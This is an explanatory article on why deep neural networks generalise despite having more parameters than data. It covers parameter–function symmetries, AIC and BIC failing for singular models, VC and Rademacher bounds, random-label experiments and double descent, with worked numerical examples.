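# Parameter Count, Complexity and Initialisation in Deep Neural Networks

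## Networks, parameters and the need for assumptions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training sets the parameters using examples. A deep network computes its output in several successive stages, called layers. Many deep networks have far more parameters than training examples.

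Deep networks often predict well, even though older statistical advice held that models with so many parameters should predict badly. Such a model can match its examples in countless ways, most of which are useless for anything else. Researchers still disagree about why deep networks predict well anyway.

### Layers, weights and training

Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, the bias (unrelated to the "inductive bias" discussed below). The unit then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The whole layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. A very common activation function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can be written σ(z) = max(0,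 z). Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first unit compute max(0, x − 1) and the second max(0, 2 − x), and let the output be twice the first plus three times the second. At x = 0 the hidden units give 0 and 2, so the output is 6. At x = 3 they give 2 and 0, so the output is 4. This network has seven parameters: two incoming weights (1 and −1), two hidden biases (−1 and 2), two outgoing weights (2 and 3) and an output bias, which is zero here.

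A somewhat larger network, which will be useful throughout, comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and a single binary output. The first hidden layer has 7 × 40 weights and 40 biases, the second has 40 × 40 weights and 40 biases, and the output has 40 weights and one bias, for a total of 2,001 parameters. Seven binary inputs allow only 128 combinations, so the network has more than fifteen parameters for every input it could receive.

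The loss measures how wrong a network is during training, for instance as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ). Take a model with a single weight, ŷ = wx, and one example, x = 2 with correct answer 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so a step of size 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

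Gradient descent usually starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a distribution such as a bell curve centred on zero. The rule for this draw is the network's initialisation. Randomness is needed because if all the hidden units in a layer began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would have identical slopes, and ordinary gradient descent would keep them identical throughout training. A layer of 40 units could then compute only what a single unit can.

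### A curve through four points

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The instrument reads half a unit too high at the second point and half a unit too low at the third, so the data are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. One analyst fits a straight line, which has two parameters, and gets y = 0.15 + 0.9x. A second analyst fits a cubic, which has four, and gets y = x + 0.5x(x − 1.5)(x − 3). Both then predict the true value at two new points.

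| | Straight line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Training error (mean squared) | 0.11 | 0 |
| Prediction at x = 2.5 (truth 2.5) | 2.4 | 1.875 |
| Prediction at x = 4 (truth 4) | 3.75 | 9 |
| Test error (mean squared) | 0.04 | 12.7 |

Training error is the error on the examples used for fitting, and test error is the error on examples held out from fitting. A model generalises well if its test error is low. The cubic interpolates, meaning it passes through every training example exactly. It also overfits, because matching the two faulty readings makes its predictions worse at the new points.

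Interpolation and overfitting are different things, although they occur together here. If the instrument had been perfect, the cubic through the four points would have been y = x itself, with zero error everywhere. The error arose because the measurements were noisy and the cubic could fit the noise only by swinging away from the line.

Once a model has more parameters than data points, a perfect fit no longer determines a single curve. With a fifth parameter, we can add any multiple c of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the cubic without changing its fit, because the product is zero at all four measured points. At x = 4 the product equals 24, so the prediction there becomes 9 + 24c, which can be any number. Some of these curves predict well (c = −5/24 gives the right answer at x = 4) and others give absurd predictions, but all of them have zero training error.

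Scientists distrusted spare parameters long before deep learning. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2004) recalled showing Enrico Fermi in 1953 that his group's calculations of how mesons scatter off protons agreed with Fermi's measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used, and Dyson said four. Fermi replied that John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and with a fifth could make it wiggle its trunk. Fifty years later, Dyson thought Fermi had been right, because no theory of the forces involved could have worked before quarks were discovered.

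The remark was sound advice to a physicist in 1953, but it is less reliable as a rule about counting parameters. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) points out that nobody had properly defined the elephant problem, and that earlier attempts to solve it do not fully meet its terms. Laurent Boué showed that a single parameter is enough to approximate any dataset, in a paper whose abstract is quoted by the blogger telescoper in *How to fit any dataset with a single parameter* (2021). As a crude example, the single number 0.00151530 encodes the four readings above, and a fixed rule recovers them by reading two digits at a time. A real number can have unlimited digits, so the number of parameters means little unless we also know how precisely each must be set and what the rest of the formula does with it.

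### What the data leave open

The same looseness is clearest with the seven binary inputs. A function on them is a list of 128 labels, one for each possible input, and each label is 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. If the correct labels for 64 of the inputs are known, each of the other 64 labels can still be 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit the known labels. On each remaining input, exactly half of these functions give 0 and half give 1. Only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the 64 unknown labels right. More data reduce the number of functions but don't remove the difficulty, since even after 127 labels two functions are left, and they differ on the one remaining input.

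In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this case experimentally. One of their learners picked uniformly at random among all the functions that fit 64 training labels. It predicted the other 64 labels no better than a coin toss.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version that averages a learner's error on unseen inputs over every possible function, weighting each function equally. If there are k possible labels, the average error is (k − 1)/k for every learner, which is one half with two labels and nine tenths with ten. This holds because, under equal weighting, the label of an unseen input is equally likely to be any of the k, however much training data the learner has seen.

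Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a learner predicting whether bowls of oatmeal are tasty. The bowls have three binary features (temperature, colour and smell), which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner already knows whether six of them are tasty. The remaining two kinds can be labelled in four ways. Any prediction for these two kinds will be entirely right under one labelling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, the error is therefore one half whatever the learner predicts.

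Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning methods, holds back part of the data and selects the method that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation instead selects the method that predicts it worst. David Wolpert (2020), who published the first of these theorems, notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that over the set of all possible problems, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse.

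Most critics object to the equal weighting. Lattimore and Hutter remark that if all functions are equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as good a guess as blue for tomorrow's. Equal weighting therefore makes learning impossible by construction. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that a uniformly drawn labelling almost never has any structure to exploit, whereas real datasets have plenty. They argue that a single learner with a general preference for simple patterns can therefore work in many different fields.

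Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform weighting as a tool and never recommended it as a description of the world. He insists that simply calling the real world non-uniform doesn't justify any particular method, because a non-uniform world could just as well favour a rival. What matters, he says, is how well a learner matches the problems it actually meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who must justify putting any objective probability distribution over possible worlds, let alone a uniform one. Their argument seems stronger. But they still accept a weaker claim, which needs no averaging and is enough for present purposes. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well.

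So every successful learner relies on something besides its data, called its inductive bias. Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. They distinguish representational bias, which concerns the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches among them. In a deep network, the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) is mostly a representational bias, and gradient descent is mostly a procedural one. The random starting weights don't fit neatly into either category. A network makes an assumption in this sense whenever it favours some of the 2^64 fitting functions over others, whether or not its designers intended it to.

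### Many settings of the weights, one function

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, but the function those weights compute determines its predictions. Valle Pérez and colleagues define the parameter–function map, which takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes with that setting. For their Boolean network, the map goes from a 2,001-dimensional parameter space to a finite set of at most 2^128 functions, and they checked that the network can express almost all of them.

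The map is many-to-one. In the hand-worked network above, the first hidden unit had incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second had −1, 2 and 3. Exchanging the two units gives a different point in parameter space, but the output is the same sum with its two terms in the other order. A layer of d units has d! such orderings (d! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d). For 40 units that is about 8 × 10^47. The Boolean network has two such layers, so for each typical setting of its weights, about 7 × 10^95 other settings compute exactly the same function.

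Other changes to the parameters also leave the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them by type of network. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the small network, for example, 0.2 × max(0, 10x − 10) equals 2 × max(0, x − 1). Each ReLU unit has one such free scaling factor. The Boolean network has 80 hidden units, so at least 80 of its 2,001 dimensions are redundant. Scaling does not work with tanh, but one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

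This list is not always complete. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce further redundancy at particular settings of the weights, and proves that a sizeable region of parameter space has none of it. One such redundancy arises when a unit in the second hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. Its inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative, so it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the network's output.

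These symmetries make the parameter count a doubtful measure of what a network has learned. They also make distance in parameter space a poor measure of how much two networks differ, since networks with very different weights may compute the same function. But the reorderings don't explain why a network would be more likely to compute one function than another. Any setting in which all the hidden units differ has the same number of reorderings, whatever function it computes. If some functions occupy far more of parameter space than others, the reason must lie elsewhere in the map from parameters to functions.

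Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why networks with more parameters than they need generalise at all and how an engineer can make a good network slightly better. People often confuse these two questions. The first is harder, and answering it means finding out what measures a trained network's complexity, if the number of parameters does not, and what assumptions are built into the network by its architecture and random starting weights before training.

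## What a parameter count measures

Counting parameters is a sound way to compare the kind of models statisticians devised it for, because the count appears in formulas proven for those models. Deep networks violate one assumption of those proofs.

### Penalties for extra parameters

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Extra parameters can raise the best achievable likelihood but never lower it, so, as Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, pointed out, choosing by likelihood alone always leads to the largest model. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had already proposed subtracting one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Schwarz proposed a penalty that grows with the amount of data. If L̂ is the highest likelihood that a model with d parameters reaches on n observations, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information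 criterion (BIC) are

AIC = ln L̂ − d

BIC = ln L̂ − (d/2) ln n

and the analyst picks the model with the highest score. (Many textbooks multiply both by −2 and look for the lowest.) The unit is the nat: one extra nat multiplies the likelihood by e, about 2.72.

If the instrument's errors in the previous section's four noisy readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cubic's log-likelihood is 0.9 nats higher than the straight line's. For the cubic's two extra parameters, AIC subtracts 2 nats and BIC subtracts ln 4, about 1.4 nats. The line therefore scores better under both, and it also predicted better at the new points. However, four readings are too few for either formula, since both are large-sample approximations.

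The two penalties differ because AIC and BIC have different aims. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data. On average, fitting one unneeded parameter to noise raises the log-likelihood of the training data by half a nat and lowers that of an equally large new sample by half a nat, so the training log-likelihood is one nat too high per parameter. BIC is meant to select the model that is most probable given the data. According to MIT's course note *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), if one of the candidate models is true, the chance that BIC selects the smallest true one approaches certainty as the data grow. AIC still has some chance of selecting a larger one. If none of the candidates is true, it is less clear which criterion to use.

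### Where BIC's penalty comes from

A Bayesian judges a model by its marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over all parameter settings and weighted by a prior chosen before seeing the data. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, sketch how the penalty follows. With plenty of data, only settings close to the best one contribute noticeably to the average, and the likelihood near that point is shaped like a bell curve.

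With a single parameter and n observations, the likelihood at distance u from the best setting is roughly L̂ exp(−nIu²/2), where I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation determines the parameter. The area under this curve is L̂√(2π/(nI)), which contains a factor of 1/√n. With d parameters there are d such factors. Their product is n^(−d/2), and its logarithm is −(d/2) ln n. A hundred times more data makes the peak ten times narrower in every direction, which lowers this term by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per parameter.

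The calculation requires I to be greater than zero in every direction. If changing a parameter doesn't change the model's predictions, then I = 0 and the likelihood is flat in that direction. It stays flat with more data, so the parameter warrants no penalty, but BIC still subtracts half of ln n for it.

### Eleven million parameters and 50,000 images

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. BIC's penalty for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is half the parameter count times the log of the number of training images, which is 5,500,000 × ln 50,000, or about 59.5 million nats.

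Uniform guessing gives each correct label a probability of one tenth, so its log-likelihood is −50,000 × ln 10, about −115,000 nats. A perfect classifier gives every correct label a probability of 1 and has a log-likelihood of zero, so no network can gain more than 115,000 nats over guessing. That is about one five-hundredth of the BIC penalty. Guessing has no parameters and therefore no penalty, so it scores better under BIC, and also under AIC, where the network's penalty is 11 million nats. With this many images, no model with more than about 21,000 parameters can beat guessing under BIC, however well it predicts.

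This is bad advice. One network discussed below has 1.65 million parameters and a BIC penalty of 8.9 million nats, yet it labels 89% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues describe the same argument against deep networks and say it contains "a serious mathematical error". BIC's derivation holds only for regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. Statisticians call all other models singular. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that AIC also requires regularity.

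Neural networks meet neither condition, because of the reorderings and rescalings described in the previous section. Murfet and colleagues show that feedforward ReLU networks have flat directions at every nontrivial setting of their weights. The premise that the data determine every parameter is therefore false.

Drton and Plummer measured the effect in a much smaller model, a mixture of two bell curves with three parameters, which are the two means and the share of the data that comes from each curve. They generated samples of 50 to 100 observations and estimated how fast the marginal likelihood fell as the sample grew. When the data came from two separate curves, it fell as fast as it would with 2.98 ordinary parameters, almost exactly what BIC predicts. When the data came from a single curve, it fell as fast as it would with 1.62 (the theoretical value is 1.5). The model can fit a single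 curve with both means set to the same value, and the mixing share then has no effect, so the penalty for a parameter depends on the data as well as on the model.

Rescaling creates too few flat directions to reduce BIC's penalty much for large networks. In the Boolean network of the previous section, they account for only 80 of 2,001 dimensions, which would cut the penalty by 4%. Any large reduction has to come from other directions that the data constrain only loosely. Watanabe's corrected criterion, which a later section explains, replaces d/2 with a coefficient that reflects these directions. BIC can still be useful when its premise fails. Drton and Plummer call it a state-of-the-art method for many singular problems, such as choosing the number of components in a mixture model.

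### Measuring what a class of functions can fit

Statistical learning theory measures capacity directly instead of counting parameters. Its best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A class of functions shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to label the points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one.

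A rule that labels a number 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise has one parameter, the threshold. Changing the threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so the capacity of these rules, measured by VC dimension, is 1. A linear classifier with k inputs has k + 1 parameters (k weights and a bias), and its VC dimension is also k + 1.

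A deep network's VC dimension can exceed its parameter count because one weight can encode many labels. For ReLU networks with W parameters in L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W, and that some networks reach order WL log(W/L). Apart from the logarithm, the maximum is about depth times parameter count. In the construction behind the lower bound, each of n weights stores m labels in its binary digits. The first layer selects the weight that holds the input's label, and the later layers read its digits a few at a time.

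A low VC dimension V limits the gap between training and test error. With high probability, the gap is at most about √(V/n) for every function in the class, up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units has 1.7 million parameters, and its depth times its parameter count is about 6.9 million. Using that product as V, the bound for 50,000 training images is about 12. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous.

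Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs and asks how well a class can match coin flips. Give each of n inputs a random label σ_i of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best, and average over all possible coin flips:

R = E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

If the class contains one function, R is 0. If it contains only the two constant functions, always +1 and always −1, R is 0.375 for four inputs and about 0.08 for a hundred, because a large number of coin flips usually comes out close to half heads. If the class can fit every labelling, R is 1.

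Both definitions describe the whole class of functions from which training chooses, not the function it finds. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) separates expressive capacity, which is a property of the class, from effective complexity, which is a property of one function in it. For example, the class ax² + bx + c can express parabolas, but if the fitted value of a is zero, the result is a straight line. A bound based on the class treats that line as the most complicated parabola available.

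### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such bounds can explain little about real networks. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The results below are for four networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). With the true labels, all four reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

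| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy was bound to be near 10%. Surprisingly, the networks memorised the labels easily, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Networks also fitted images whose pixels Zhang and colleagues had shuffled or replaced with noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

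These networks therefore have a Rademacher complexity close to 1, the highest possible value, which makes the bound based on it vacuous. The small Inception's architecture, parameter count and optimiser were the same in the run that scored 10%, so any explanation of its 86% on true labels must also involve the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks were effectively choosing from a simple class, training error on random labels would have been high, which it was not.

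The small Inception and the larger fully connected network in the table have nearly the same number of parameters, and both fit random labels perfectly. Their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 percentage points, so neither parameter count nor the capacity to memorise can explain the difference.

Explicit regularisation doesn't explain much of the generalisation either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but small next to its lead over the 10% expected by chance. Regularisation can matter more in particular cases, as when AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

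In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) replies that none of this is special to neural networks. He reports that a Gaussian process reproduces the CIFAR-10 results, fitting noisy labels perfectly and still generalising reasonably. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the modeller specifies by choosing how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. It can fit almost any labels, but it gives smooth or otherwise orderly functions much more probability than erratic ones. Wilson also reports that the marginal likelihood falls as more labels are altered, so this measure does distinguish true labels from random ones.

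The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian kernel methods, which are closely related to Gaussian processes, can generalise well without regularisation. Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't explain the results, but says that other long-standing theories do, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which are covered in a later section. His reply refutes the claim that only deep learning can both memorise noise and predict well. He does not explain which functions a deep network is biased towards, or why Inception's bias suits photographs better than that of a fully connected network.

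### Shrinking the class

After 2016, many researchers tried to measure only the functions that training is likely to find, usually by bounding the size of the weights or how far they move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that in some cases no such measure can explain why networks generalise.

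Both the VC and the Rademacher guarantees rely on uniform convergence, which requires that, for all but a small fraction of possible training sets, the gap between training and test error is small for every function in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter first tested published bounds on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time. With m training examples, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and multiply the bounds by more than six. The bounds were better with larger batches.

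They then proved a failure in a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label y (+1 or −1), and a very large number D of pure noise coordinates. After one pass of gradient descent, the signal part of the classifier contributes 4y to its output on any input. The noise part has memorised the training examples and contributes about 32y on each of them, for a total near 36y. On a fresh input, the noise part's contribution is random, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), where m is the number of training examples. If D is a thousand times m, the standard deviation is about 1, so the signal's 4y nearly always determines the sign of the output and the test error is tiny.

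Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set changes the classifier's output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it misclassifies every example. The reversed set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform guarantee must hold on nearly all probable training sets, and excluding a small fraction of them cannot remove every pair of original and reversed sets. The guarantee must therefore allow for a gap of almost 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and that predict almost perfectly.

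Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the resulting points, although it did well on new ones. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points.

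The proof covers two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed test error. It would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to get one from existing tools. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter designed the data for the proof, so the failure remains a conjecture for photographs or text.

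### Two counterexamples to counting

A rule with one parameter a labels a number x as 1 if sin(ax) is positive and 0 otherwise. To give the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can set a = 101π, because sin(10.1π) is positive, sin(1.01π) is negative and sin(0.101π) is positive. For any number of points 10^(−i), we can produce any labels by starting with a = π and adding 10^i × π for each point that should get the label 0. Each added term makes the sine negative at its own point. It changes ax by a multiple of 2π at the larger points and by too little to change the sine's sign at the smaller ones. The rule therefore shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

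The capacity comes from the digits of a, as with the single number that encoded the four readings. It also depends on a convenient choice of points. The rule cannot give the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1 for any value of a, but the definition of VC dimension requires only that some set of each size can be shattered.

In a contrasting example, Wilson fits a polynomial with many coefficients w_j and adds a penalty Σ γ^j w_j² to the loss, with γ greater than 1. The penalty is much larger for a coefficient on a high power of x than for an equally large one on a low power. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the loss if it is on x and 32,768 if it is on x^15.

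The cubic that passes through all four noisy readings is 3.25x − 2.25x² + 0.5x³, and its penalty with γ = 2 is 43.4. The straight line 0.15 + 0.9x has a penalty of 1.6, and its misfit to the readings adds 0.9 nats, for a total of 2.5. A polynomial of order 15 has sixteen coefficients and can represent either curve. Minimising the penalised loss gives it a total of 2.5 or less, so the fitted polynomial is far from the cubic.

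Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with such a penalty on three regression problems, repeating each fit 100 times. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every training-set size. A penalised polynomial of order 150 gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated patterns and could also fit pure noise perfectly, much as Zhang's networks could. The number of coefficients had almost no effect on the outcome, though the penalty is an assumption and would hurt performance on data whose pattern lay only in the high powers. Wilson adds that a well-known textbook example, in which the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of middling order, depends on a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that shrinks the higher ones, that preference can disappear.

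### What the count is still good for

A parameter count remains a good measure of how much memory and computation a network needs. At 16 bits each, 11 million parameters take up 22 megabytes. Running a network on one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, and training takes about three times as much computation per token.

The count also helps to predict performance within a family of similar networks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss of language models with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where E, A and B are constants. Doubling N shrinks the second term by about a fifth. Such formulas are called scaling laws. In this one, extra parameters always lower the expected loss on new text, whereas in AIC and BIC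 every parameter counts against the model. (In some other settings test error rises and then falls again as networks grow, a pattern known as double descent.)

Many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes a model with 235 billion parameters trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 150 tokens per parameter. BIC's penalty for this model would be about 3.7 trillion nats. A gain of just one nat per token over guessing would add 36 trillion nats to the log-likelihood, so the network easily beats guessing under BIC, although BIC's premise fails here as much as it does for an image classifier. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset, so the parameters usually far outnumber the examples again.

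Even the count is ambiguous for this model, because it is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only 22 billion of the 235 billion parameters are active for any one token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It is more than four times as large as the Qwen model by total count, but only about one and a half times as large by active count. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count largely determines the computation per token.

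## Double descent and the effective number of parameters

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gains parameters. The first fall and the rise form the U-shaped curve of statistics textbooks, in which a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and a larger one begins to fit noise. The second fall seems to contradict the textbooks, and usually starts near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model fits every training example exactly.

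### Where the peak lies

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they trained a model on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model computed N random wave-like functions of the pixels (random Fourier features) and fitted only the weights that combine them. As N grew, test error first fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, one feature per image, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. A kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did best.

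Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digit images, gave a similar curve. Each network has ten outputs, one per digit class, so an exact fit means matching 40,000 target values. The threshold lay at about 40,000 parameters. Each hidden unit adds 795 parameters (784 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights), so the threshold corresponds to about 50 hidden units.

By the same rule, ImageNet's million images and thousand classes would require about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks have. Belkin and colleagues conclude that the U-shaped curve describes those networks better. But the rule is rough. Zhang and colleagues' larger Inception network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters, because giving an image its assigned label is easier than matching a thousand target values exactly.

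Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the finding to modern networks. They trained ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels randomised. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks could just fit the training set. Test error could also rise and fall again during a single long training run.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that test error most often fell steadily as networks grew, without a peak. Double descent appeared when the training labels contained added noise.

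Researchers had also observed double descent before it had that name, and older papers called it peaking. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 paper by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, and lists work by Manfred Opper and colleagues from 1990 and by Robert Duin from 2000. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most statisticians missed it because they either worked with a small, fixed set of features or penalised large coefficients, which hides the peak.

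### Minimum-norm regression

Double descent occurs even in linear regression, where one can calculate the whole curve. With more features p than examples n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Minimum-norm regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. If the only example has features (1, 2) and label 5, the coefficients (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it, but minimum-norm regression picks (1, 2) because its sum of squares is 5 rather than 25. Gradient descent that starts from zero also finds the minimum-norm solution, because every step adds multiples of the training inputs and so never moves the coefficients in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

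The peak arises because an exact fit with no spare features can require very large coefficients. Suppose two examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and noise makes their labels 0 and 1. The only exact fit has coefficients (0, 10), so the model multiplies any variation in the second feature on new inputs by ten. If we add a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm fit becomes about (0, 0.1, 0.99). This still fits the noise, but its largest coefficient is about a tenth as large. Belkin and colleagues saw the same effect when they fitted ten points with random ReLU features. Going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the scaled norm of the coefficients from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

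Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the size of the error. In the simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. The labels are a linear function of the features, with coefficients β, plus noise of variance 1. Beyond this unavoidable noise, the expected squared error on a new example has two parts. Variance is the error that comes from noise in the training labels, and bias (in the statistical sense, squared) is the error that would remain without any noise. For features that follow a bell curve,

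variance = p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

bias = 0 if p ≤ n, and (1 − n/p)‖β‖² if p > n

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. For large n and p the variance depends only on the ratio γ = p/n, and Hastie and colleagues give it as γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it. With n = 100, these limits give 9 at p = 90 and 10 at p = 110, slightly below the exact values of 10 and 11. The table takes n = 100 and ‖β‖² = 4. Its last column shows ridge regression, explained below, with the best possible penalty.

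| Features p | Variance | Bias | Total error | Total error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.40 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.36 | 11.5 | 1.71 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

Past the threshold, the variance falls because the model can spread its response to the noise over more coefficients. The bias rises, because 100 examples span only 100 directions in the space of features and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. With 1,000 isotropic features, it therefore misses nine tenths of the signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 4, and the 1,000-feature model hardly improves on that. The error does fall a second time here, but this doesn't help, since the lowest error with more than 100 features is three times the error with 50.

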